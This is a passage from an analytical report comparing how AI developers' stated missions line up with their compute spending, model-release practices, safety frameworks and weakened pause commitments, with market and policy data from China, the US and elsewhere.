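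The hacking results changed between versions of the model card. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored highest on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, with 80.4%. Opus 4.8 scored zero because it had refused every task. On 20 July SpaceXAI replaced that zero with 78.1%, from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, and added two models that scored higher than Grok 4.5: Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. Grok 4.5 therefore scored close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners, and Cursor offered Grok 4.5 to users on every plan.

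Another part of the card measures how well the model can help train its own successors, for example by finding faults in training runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat this ability as a possible danger because it could speed up AI development beyond human control, but SpaceXAI presents it as a benefit to users. SpaceXAI kept the heading "R&D enablement" in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* for its next model, which came out in August.

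Cursor added its own cybersecurity safeguards to Grok 4.5, according to Forkast. On 13 August it announced an outside certificate for the security and reliability of its agents, the kind of assurance business customers ask for. Its stated purpose hardly changed after the sale. Cursor (2026) said it still wanted to help ambitious people spend less time writing code. Its new owner has a laboratory with an AGI goal, so under the sorting rule Cursor would now count as part of a mixed company, even though its own mission statement would still look product-first.

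### Meta and Alibaba name superintelligence

Meta's change of direction was one of degree, since Zuckerberg had already named general intelligence as a long-term goal in January 2024. He also said then that Meta would release its work openly if it could do so responsibly. That July he published an essay in favour of open models, arguing that Meta could afford to give them away because it didn't make its money by selling access. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

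In June 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an open letter the following month, Zuckerberg promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" and wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, without the weights, though it hoped to release later versions openly.

Meta is the best example among these companies of release practice changing after a change of mission, and the change fits Zuckerberg's safety explanation. Meta's tests of Muse Spark also covered loss of control, which its earlier safety framework had left out. But Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason, because by 2025 rivals were learning from Meta's open models while Meta was spending very large sums on researchers and data centres. Meta still published weights in 2024, when it already had an AGI goal,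 so that goal alone wasn't enough to change its release practice.

The change could raise or lower frontier risk. Keeping the weights private gives Meta more control over the model, but a laboratory devoted to superintelligence may add more capability. Meta also increased its spending plans before the new name, raising planned capital spending for 2025 to between $64 billion and $72 billion in April of that year.

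On a call with investors on 20 February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main AI objective and said it would invest more in cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years than it had in the previous ten. Four days later, Alibaba put the amount at 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion.

In September, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AI would develop in three stages, first learning from people, then acting on their behalf, and finally improving itself until it surpassed them. He called the last stage artificial superintelligence and said Alibaba would add to the 380 billion yuan.

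Neither declaration coincided with a clear change in how Alibaba released its models. It withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, before both declarations, and did the same with Qwen3-Max in September. In between, it published the weights of many Qwen3 models. Alibaba did spend heavily, as Wu's words suggested, but it still had no public safety framework in June 2026.

### 01.AI and Character.AI give up large models

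Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business, founded 01.AI in 2023 to build general-purpose models. Its open-weight Yi models drew attention that year, but the company struggled to pay for larger ones. In January 2025 it announced a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud division, and many of the people who had trained its largest models moved there. In March it launched a business platform that ran on DeepSeek's models.

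An AI-generated summary published with Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) attributes 01.AI's retreat to high research costs and competition from DeepSeek, and lists healthcare and gaming among the company's new markets. Cost was probably the earlier cause, because 01.AI announced the joint laboratory more than two weeks before the release of R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous.

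01.AI almost certainly adds less to AI capabilities now than it would have if it had kept training large models. The overall reduction in frontier risk is smaller, because its former staff moved to Alibaba, which named AGI as its main objective the next month, and its customers now use a model from DeepSeek, a company with an AGI mission. 01.AI's choice did little to spread DeepSeek's model, since the weights were already public. 01.AI never published the safety framework it promised. It has less need for one now that it only adapts other companies' models, but DeepSeek had no framework either.

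Two former Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the American companion-app company Character.AI in 2021. They described their goal as "personalized superintelligence" and trained their own large models to reach it. In August 2024 Google hired both men and around 30 of their colleagues and licensed the company's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models because many good ones were now available.

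Character.AI, the remaining company, dropped both the goal of AGI and the work toward it. Wired described the change a year later in *Character.AI Gave Up on AGI. Now It's Selling Stories* (2025). By then the company's main business was entertainment. Its users chat and make up stories with invented characters.

Two deaths that led to lawsuits against the company happened before the Google deal, when the founders were still in charge and still talked about superintelligence. A 13-year-old girl died in November 2023, and her parents sued in 2025. A 14-year-old boy died in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. The dates therefore don't support the view that product harm replaced frontier risk when the company gave up its superintelligence goal. Having that goal did not prevent the harm, which came too early to have been caused by giving it up.

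Most of the company's later safety measures were about children. It added parental controls and a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

The retreat may even have increased frontier risk slightly. Character.AI had trained its models for conversation, and they were never among the best at coding or science, so ending that work removed little dangerous capability. Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind most current language models, became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project. He probably adds more capability there than he did at Character.AI. However, Google tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and nothing suggests that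 Character.AI did so to the same extent.

Both retreats therefore moved people to companies that had more compute and at least part of which had an AGI goal. A count of companies would show two fewer developers of large models but would not reflect these moves.

### Moonshot returns to core models

Moonshot changed its conduct twice without changing its mission. Yang Zhilin founded the company in 2023 to reach AGI, but in 2024 it was best known for its Kimi chatbot and spent heavily to attract users to it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Moonshot refocused on its underlying models, according to the same Caixin summary. It cut its advertising, and in July 2025 it published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

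During the chatbot phase, Moonshot behaved much like a product-first company. Its conduct in 2024 suggested that more advertising and a better app would follow, but its mission, which suggested larger models, turned out to be the better predictor. Moonshot returned to core models only after its rival DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese laboratory could win users around the world with a strong open model and very little marketing, so the return was also good business.

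Moonshot changed how it released its models more than it changed its aim. Before K2, people mostly used its best models through its own app and paid service. Afterwards, anyone could download them, and companies including Cursor built on them. The open release helped Cursor, a product-first company, gain experience in training models before it moved towards the frontier.

Moonshot's safety work did not change when the company returned to core models. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro more than a year later.

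### OpenAI becomes a mass-market seller

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It has kept an AGI mission while selling ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people, and in early 2026 it started testing advertisements. Its tax filings record in unusual detail how it has described its purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduces the wording for every year from 2016 to 2024.

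| Years covered | Main features of the wording |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Small changes only |
| 2021 | Makes building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" the mission; adds responsible deployment |
| 2022–2023 | Adds the word "safely" |
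| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version, which became public in November 2025, leaves out "safely" and every other mention of safety. In the wording Gioino reproduces, "safely" appears only for 2022 and 2023, and the earlier versions refer to "safe" AI, although she writes that "safely" had appeared in every previous filing. The same edit removed the promise to be free of a need for financial return, which may be stronger evidence of how OpenAI had changed.

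Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, takes it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also argues that if the mission doesn't mention safety, it will be hard to hold the boards of the foundation and the company legally accountable for safety.

OpenAI says that its goal of benefiting humanity stayed the same when the wording changed, and that it planned to reach that goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. The history of the wording partly supports this, because OpenAI had already used the 2024 version as its public mission statement since 2018. OpenAI seems to have updated the tax filing to match that statement, so the missing word is only weak evidence that its intentions changed.

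That doesn't answer Ebrahim's legal point. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation, the original non-profit, now owns 26% of the business. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, so it has more control than its share of the equity suggests. Under an agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security, but that mission is the version without the word "safe".

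Investors had pressed for the restructuring. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt if the company had not changed its legal form. These terms resemble the conditional gifts in Besley and Ghatak's model, except that OpenAI's investors asked for a structure that did not cap their profits, not for a change to the AGI goal.

Most of the important changes in OpenAI's conduct came before the new wording. In February 2019 it delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about misuse. The next year it offered GPT-3 only through a paid service, and it has kept its flagship models closed since. The sentence about openness disappeared from its filings around the same time. The exact order is uncertain because the filings come out long after the years they cover.

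OpenAI also disbanded its superintelligence safety team in May 2024, when its latest filings still included the word "safely". It acted on SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra after the word had disappeared, so whether the word appeared was not a good guide to what OpenAI did. Its spending on research compute kept rising as it became a mass-market seller, so that change did not lead it away from the frontier.

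### The order of events

| Company | Stated aim | Compute | Release practice | Safety documents | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Added superintelligence, November 2025 | Rose after a contractual cap ended | Began offering adjustable in-house models | Framework before; model reports after | New contract |
| Cursor | Almost unchanged | Rose ten- to twentyfold for the new model | Hosted before and after | Model card six days after launch | Need for its own model and more chips |
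| Meta | General intelligence, then superintelligence in June 2025 | Rose | Open flagship, then closed | Framework before; wider tests after | Higher spending plans |
| Alibaba | AGI in February 2025, superintelligence in September | Rose | Mixed before and after | No public framework by June 2026 | Words and money in the same week |
| 01.AI | General models, then industry applications in 2025 | Fell | Own open models, then mostly other companies' | Promised a framework but published none | Cost pressure |
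| Character.AI | Superintelligence, then entertainment | Fell for model training | Hosted before and after | Mostly about children | Founders' move to Google |
| Moonshot | AGI throughout | Moved towards core models | Closed, then open | Hacking tests over a year later | DeepSeek's success |
| OpenAI | AGI throughout; "safely" dropped in the 2024 filing | Rose | Closed flagships since 2020 | System cards before and after | Most changes in conduct |

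Compute was what most often changed along with the mission. It rose at the three companies that took up superintelligence as a goal and fell at the two that gave up building large models. But Cursor increased its compute sharply without a new mission, and the new aim didn't clearly come before the money or event that made it possible in any of the eight cases. Alibaba comes closest, with a gap of four days.

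The companies' release practices moved in different directions. Meta closed its flagship model after making superintelligence its goal, while Moonshot opened its models without changing its AGI mission. Safety documents had the least connection to changes in aim. Microsoft and Meta both published safety frameworks in February 2025 because they had promised to in Seoul, months before either set up a superintelligence team. Alibaba, which had made no such promise, still had no framework.

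The eight cases are also not fully independent, because some share a cause. DeepSeek's rise in early 2025 affected both 01.AI and Moonshot, in opposite directions, and probably put pressure on Meta and Alibaba as well. Microsoft's new freedom and OpenAI's new structure came from the same negotiations. The table may reflect only four or five separate events, most of which were about money, contracts or competitors. A regulator who followed those events would often have expected the change before the company announced a new purpose.

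## Whether markets and governments push both kinds of company to the frontier

Competition could make a company's mission almost irrelevant. Suppose customers pay most for the best model, prices for older capabilities soon collapse, and investors fund whoever seems likely to build the next best model. A company that only wants to sell useful tools would then have to keep training more capable models to stay in business, just as a company that wants AGI does. If it bought models from another developer instead, that supplier could become its competitor. The evidence from 2026 supports this account fairly well for companies that sell general-purpose models, but much less well for other companies.

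### What customers pay for

Businesses were spending about $177 billion a year on using AI by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo, an American venture capital firm, estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of that money, up from 50% a year earlier. It also estimates each company's share of what businesses spend on calling models from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%.

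Open-weight models handled 19% of usage but received only 4% of spending, mostly because they are cheaper. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) gives Menlo's averages as $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. The price gap looks even wider per task. According to 虎嗅's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026), the American research firm Rhodium Group found that most Chinese frontier models complete a standard task for $0.04 to $0.50, while the top tier of Claude costs $2 to $4.

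Menlo has a stake in this conclusion because it invests in Anthropic. Its report draws on a survey of about 400 American decision-makers, so it is weak evidence about buyers in Europe or Asia. The price gap partly reflects the higher cost of running bigger models, not just a premium for capability.

Price rises in China are useful evidence because they come from companies that compete on cost. In 2026 Z.ai raised its API prices three times, MiniMax doubled its prices, and Moonshot charged more than three times as much for Kimi K3 as for its previous model (李, 2026, *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*). Even so, usage of Z.ai's platform grew more than 40-fold between the start of the year and the end of August, and Moonshot took 61% of what American businesses spent on open models. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, cautioned in the same article that the real test will come when chips are less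 scarce and customers can choose whether to keep paying.

Google's falling share fits this account less well, because its models are near the frontier, yet it lost more than half its share of API spending in a year. Buyers may care about something other than general capability, such as how well a model works as a coding agent. Or a company may lose a large share of its sales over a small shortfall in capability. If so, the pressure to lead is stronger than it appears from the price figures.

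### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It falls about 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches the score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If a company charges $1 for a task that only its newest model can do, someone would offer the same performance a year later for about 8 cents at the average rate, or little more than 1 cent at the initial rate.

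Such estimates vary a lot between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark but only a 3.2-fold fall on another. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for.

Companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. That would give any seller of models, whatever its mission, a reason to keep releasing better ones. But falling prices don't necessarily reduce profit margins, because costs fall too. Z.ai cut its cost per token by about 80% during 2026, and the gross margin on its API business rose from roughly zero to 24.6% in a year. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that cheap open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears, because the leaders' own models are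 also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

Publishing a model's weights can remove the premium much faster than technical progress does. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* summarises Epoch AI's account of GLM-5.3 Flash, a small model that Z.ai released on 26 August 2026. Z.ai published the weights and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. Other companies began hosting it within hours. By 15 September there were 26 of them, eight charging less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume fell by 70%, even though total use of the model grew by 17%.

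DeepSeek has the same problem on a larger scale. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, but that its margin on its own API sales is between 70% and 80%. So a company can earn well on a model that is months behind the frontier if it runs the model efficiently.

These losses also give companies a reason to restrict their models. Under Kimi K3's licence, any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked for up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3. If it can't collect that money, the obvious alternative would be to keep the next model's weights private, which it could do without changing its mission or its view of the dangers.

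Epoch AI found that open models small enough for a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that companies must either keep building better models or do better at other things, such as fitting AI into customers' systems. Cohere and IBM have chosen roughly the second option, so falling prices don't force every company towards the frontier.

### What investors reward

Most of these companies don't yet earn enough from sales to pay for frontier research. MiniMax, for example, spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026. Investors therefore have a lot of influence over which companies can continue this research.

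The table uses Rhodium's estimates, as reported by China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) and 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The higher figure for DeepSeek comes from Epoch AI.

| Company | Class | Annualised revenue, mid-2026 ($ billion) | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Gross margin |
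|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI-mission | 65 | 21 | 65% |
| OpenAI | AGI-mission | 40 | 34 | |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Not classified | 4 | | |
| Alibaba | Mixed | 2.4 | | |
| Z.ai | AGI-mission | 1.6–1.8 | 46 | 26% |
| Moonshot | AGI-mission | 1 | 50 | |
| MiniMax | AGI-mission | 0.8 | | 18% |
| DeepSeek | AGI-mission | 0.5–1 | 163 | 45% |

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as having no conventional business model, yet investors pay far more per dollar of revenue for DeepSeek than for Anthropic. Part of that gap may come from an error in DeepSeek's revenue estimate, since the higher estimate would halve its multiple. Even so, investors seem willing to pay for a strong research record before it leads to sales.

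Growth explains some of the other multiples. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, and a company growing that fast would have a high multiple in any industry. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August 2026. In between, it released Kimi K3, which improved both its technical reputation and its sales, so we can't tell from the rise how much each contributed.

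Investors appear to respond more to models than to mission statements. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional", but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI", according to ChinaTalk. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value after the release of Kimi K3, because investors doubted that American companies could keep their lead by outspending Chinese ones.

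Every company with a multiple in the table has an AGI mission, so the table can't show what investors would pay for a company without one. Cohere, which focuses on products, offers a rough comparison. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025, and CNBC reported annualised revenue of $240 million at the end of that year. That is a multiple of about 29, between Anthropic's and OpenAI's in 2026, so Cohere's product focus doesn't seem to have lowered its valuation much relative to revenue. But OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth about $1.4 trillion on Rhodium's figures, and a company worth $7 billion can't raise enough for a frontier training programme.

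### Application companies and their suppliers

Cursor began training its own models when its suppliers, the AI laboratories, became its rivals. According to Menlo, sales of the laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The laboratories' share of the market therefore rose from a little over a fifth to about 70%.

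An independent coding company could read those figures as a reason to train its own model or as a sign that it can do well without one, since nearly tripling in a year is strong growth. Most companies seem to take the second view. Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey did any post-training, which adapts an existing model to a company's own work, up from 6% in 2025. Of those that did, 91% relied on outside partners. Adapting a model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, and Cursor went beyond adapting models only after SpaceX gave it access to a giant data centre.

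Depending on a rival can therefore push a company to the frontier. Microsoft, which had relied on OpenAI, is the other clear example. But the companies that have responded this way had exceptional funding or partners. Outside coding, the laboratories compete less directly with their customers, so this pressure is probably weaker.

Cheap open models let application companies avoid the push to the frontier. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, has said its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap", according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A customer-service agent has little use for a model that can prove theorems. Airbnb can also switch to another open model if Alibaba stops publishing its models.

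### Selling from behind the frontier

Much of the demand for AI, by volume, is for cheap models. Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* reports that spending rose 7.6-fold between a week in January and one in November, while the average price per token fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, usage rose by 39% but spending hardly changed. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its users are probably more sensitive to price than banks or governments.

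Product-first companies have not gained much from this demand in the United States. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 95% of API spending. Chinese companies with AGI goals hold most of the cheap end of the market. In the small market for open models, Chinese developers took 89% of spending and Meta's Llama took 7%, which left about 4% for Mistral, IBM and all other publishers.

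These shares understate Mistral's and Cohere's business. Both install models on customers' own machines, which API figures may miss, and Mistral sells mainly in Europe. Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. That $400 million is still less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue by the middle of 2026.

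In January 2026, IBM reported more than $12.5 billion in generative AI sales and signed contracts since 2023, most of it for consulting. It has also built Anthropic's Claude into some of its software. A company like IBM can do well without a frontier model of its own, but its success then adds to the revenue of a company that is building one.

Z.ai's experience suggests why other companies move away from customised work. In 2025 it earned 73.7% of its revenue from installing models for governments, state companies and banks, at a gross margin of about 48.8%, compared with 18.9% for its API business. Z.ai still moved towards the API, and installations fell to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. It explained that delivery and maintenance costs don't fall much as the installation business grows. Such contracts can sustain a company that accepts slower growth, but may not be enough for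 one that needs rapid growth to attract investors.

A company can also have dangerous capabilities while staying behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in October, and Epoch AI estimated that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A product-first company that builds on such a model has to guard its dangerous capabilities, even if the company added none of them.

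### China's official aims and its founders' aims

The contrast between companies' stated goals and government policy is sharpest in China, where founders speak of AGI while official policy mainly promotes applications. The "AI Plus" programme encourages the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and science, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other physical AI a target industry.

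In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The last column adds later evidence, mostly from Brookings and from Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*.

| Evidence | The believer's case | The sceptic's case | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | The Politburo, the top party leadership, called for developing AGI in 2023 | The party newspaper explained the term as general-purpose AI; one ministry's "AGI" projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips | Policy still stresses applications and robots |
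| Company leaders | The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all spoke of AGI | Baidu's chief executive called the best current AI "far from AGI" | Alibaba has added superintelligence to its goals |
| Money | Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan over five years | That sum also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing; most leading start-ups were worth $3.3 billion or less | Investors value Moonshot at $50 billion |
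| Chips | American export controls keep companies from building large clusters | China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small sites | Chinese AI investment roughly doubled in 2026 |

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially about the government. The argument about the government has held up. Rhodium expects even an aggressive increase in state investment to go to chips rather than frontier laboratories. The state has also been willing to slow companies down. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public.

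Several investors have now bet heavily on AGI, although ChinaTalk doubted that there was a race partly because it thought none would. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times what they had raised privately in all of 2025. According to Asia Society, DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, which makes it harder to separate private ambition from national policy.

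A company in China can therefore have an AGI mission without conflicting with its government's desire for applications. The government gets better models for factories and hospitals, and the company gets customers and political support. A regulator elsewhere would learn little about Moonshot's plans from the AI Plus programme, or about Chinese policy from Moonshot's founder.

### Chips and money as causes of a product focus

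Chinese companies may focus on cheap, practical products as much because of shortages as by preference. Fortune (2026) lists tight capital, limited access to advanced chips and a small domestic profit pool as reasons they concentrate on efficiency, applications and open models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the six leading Chinese companies' AI revenue is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the companies have to grow abroad, where MiniMax already earns 60.8% of its revenue.

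The losses were too large for some companies. Z.ai lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million, about 12 yuan for every yuan it earned. Caixin Global (2025) reports that by the end of that year several of China's best-known AI start-ups had stopped building foundation models. A survey of missions in 2026 would find more product-focused Chinese companies than in 2023, partly because those start-ups could no longer afford anything else.

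Spending by China's large internet companies suggests that a shortage of chips, rather than a preference for staying small, limited their investment in AI. Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba was less affected because it could make some of its own and had better access to data centres abroad. In 2026 domestic chip production rose and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips resumed. Rhodium expects Chinese AI investment to rise by 103% this year to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion.

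Chinese companies remain well behind American ones. American data-centre investment will be about $800 billion this year, nearly six times the Chinese figure. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also analysed more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia, although they are exploring domestic chips.

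Chip shortages have limited how much Chinese laboratories can train more than they have limited how capable the resulting models are. The laboratories have found ways to get more from each chip, for example by training models that activate only some of their parameters at a time or store them less precisely. Some have also trained on American models' answers. Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models than Amodei had expected any Chinese model to come for at least another six months. Chip limits therefore seem to cause product focus in China but only partly restrain capability.

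### Governments that want their own models

In Europe and several other places, governments and large companies want AI that doesn't depend on American or Chinese suppliers. This helps product-first companies survive, because a customer who cares about control will accept a weaker model from a trusted supplier. In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch maker of the world's most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In February 2026, Mistral announced plans to spend €1.2 billion on data centres in Sweden.

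Customers who want control over their AI protect Mistral from competition at the frontier, but their spending also pays for compute that would bring it closer to the frontier. A ministry that buys from Mistral to avoid American suppliers still wants models nearly as good as theirs.

South Korea's government has explicitly pushed companies toward the frontier. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, one of them led by Naver, to build national models that would reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. In January 2026 it dropped Naver from the programme, partly because Naver's model reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Korea's rules thus penalised the cheapest way for a product company to avoid frontier training, which is to build on someone else's open model.

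In December 2024, Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards the use of a new domestic data centre. In the United Arab Emirates, G42, which has no AGI mission, is building a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster for OpenAI, which does. These governments did not need to believe in AGI to fund more capable models or larger data centres.

### Pause commitments that depend on rivals

Competition could also make companies equally careful or equally careless. The clearest evidence comes from pause commitments, which are pledges to stop developing or deploying a model if it approaches set danger thresholds. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs. Axios reports that the panel accused them of "moving the goalposts".

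Anthropic's change was the most prominent. In September 2023, it said its new Responsible Scaling Policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The February 2026 version replaced that rule with a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

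OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if safeguards kept the model's risk rating at "high" or below. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had shifted, and to announce any change to its requirements.

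Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding further checks, if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. Under the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the safeguards depended partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind reasoned that one company's precautions do little for society unless others take them too.

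Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar condition. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the risk. This rule would not have covered a model that was no more dangerous than one a rival had already released.

The companies' shared reason resembles Polborn's model, in which the least careful competitor sets everyone's level of caution. Both are more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. The reason also suits the companies commercially, because they would lose sales during a long pause.

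Under conditions like these, one kind of company can become less cautious because another kind is. Mistral and DeepSeek had no published safety framework in June 2026, so they had no pause commitment to weaken. But if either released a sufficiently dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI's clause would let OpenAI relax its own requirements. The four companies that retreated from their pause commitments all have an AGI goal somewhere in the business, and their policies are now closer to those of companies that never made such a commitment.

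Competition may not be the only reason companies weakened their policies. They have also learned that danger thresholds are hard to measure, and a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold has a legitimate reason to change it. The weaker terms also did not remove all restraint, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after it changed its policy.

### Customers, insurers and laws that reward safety

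Business customers could counter this pressure by favouring careful suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank in the same order by API share and by safety score. Three companies are too few to show a link, and the quality of their models could explain both rankings. But the rankings suggest that a relatively good safety record hasn't stopped Anthropic from winning business customers.

Customers who buy on price seem to care less about safety. DeepSeek received a failing grade in the summer index, yet in November its models held the top two places on OpenRouter for the fifth week in a row. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims are unlikely to be the companies that used it to write software.

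Insurers could make developers pay for some of that danger by charging careless ones more. So far they have mostly tried to avoid covering it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies. An exclusion should encourage caution because the company bears its own losses, but it also means that no insurer inspects the company's safeguards before setting a price.

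Laws are the strongest of the three because they apply to rivals at the same time, so a company that complies doesn't fall behind. But the size of the penalty matters. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its mid-2026 rate. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million.

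A leading company wouldn't abandon a model worth billions to avoid paying either sum, although a public finding that it broke the law might cost it more in lost customers. California's law also lets a company rewrite its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking a pause commitment that is still in force, but the company can weaken the commitment first.
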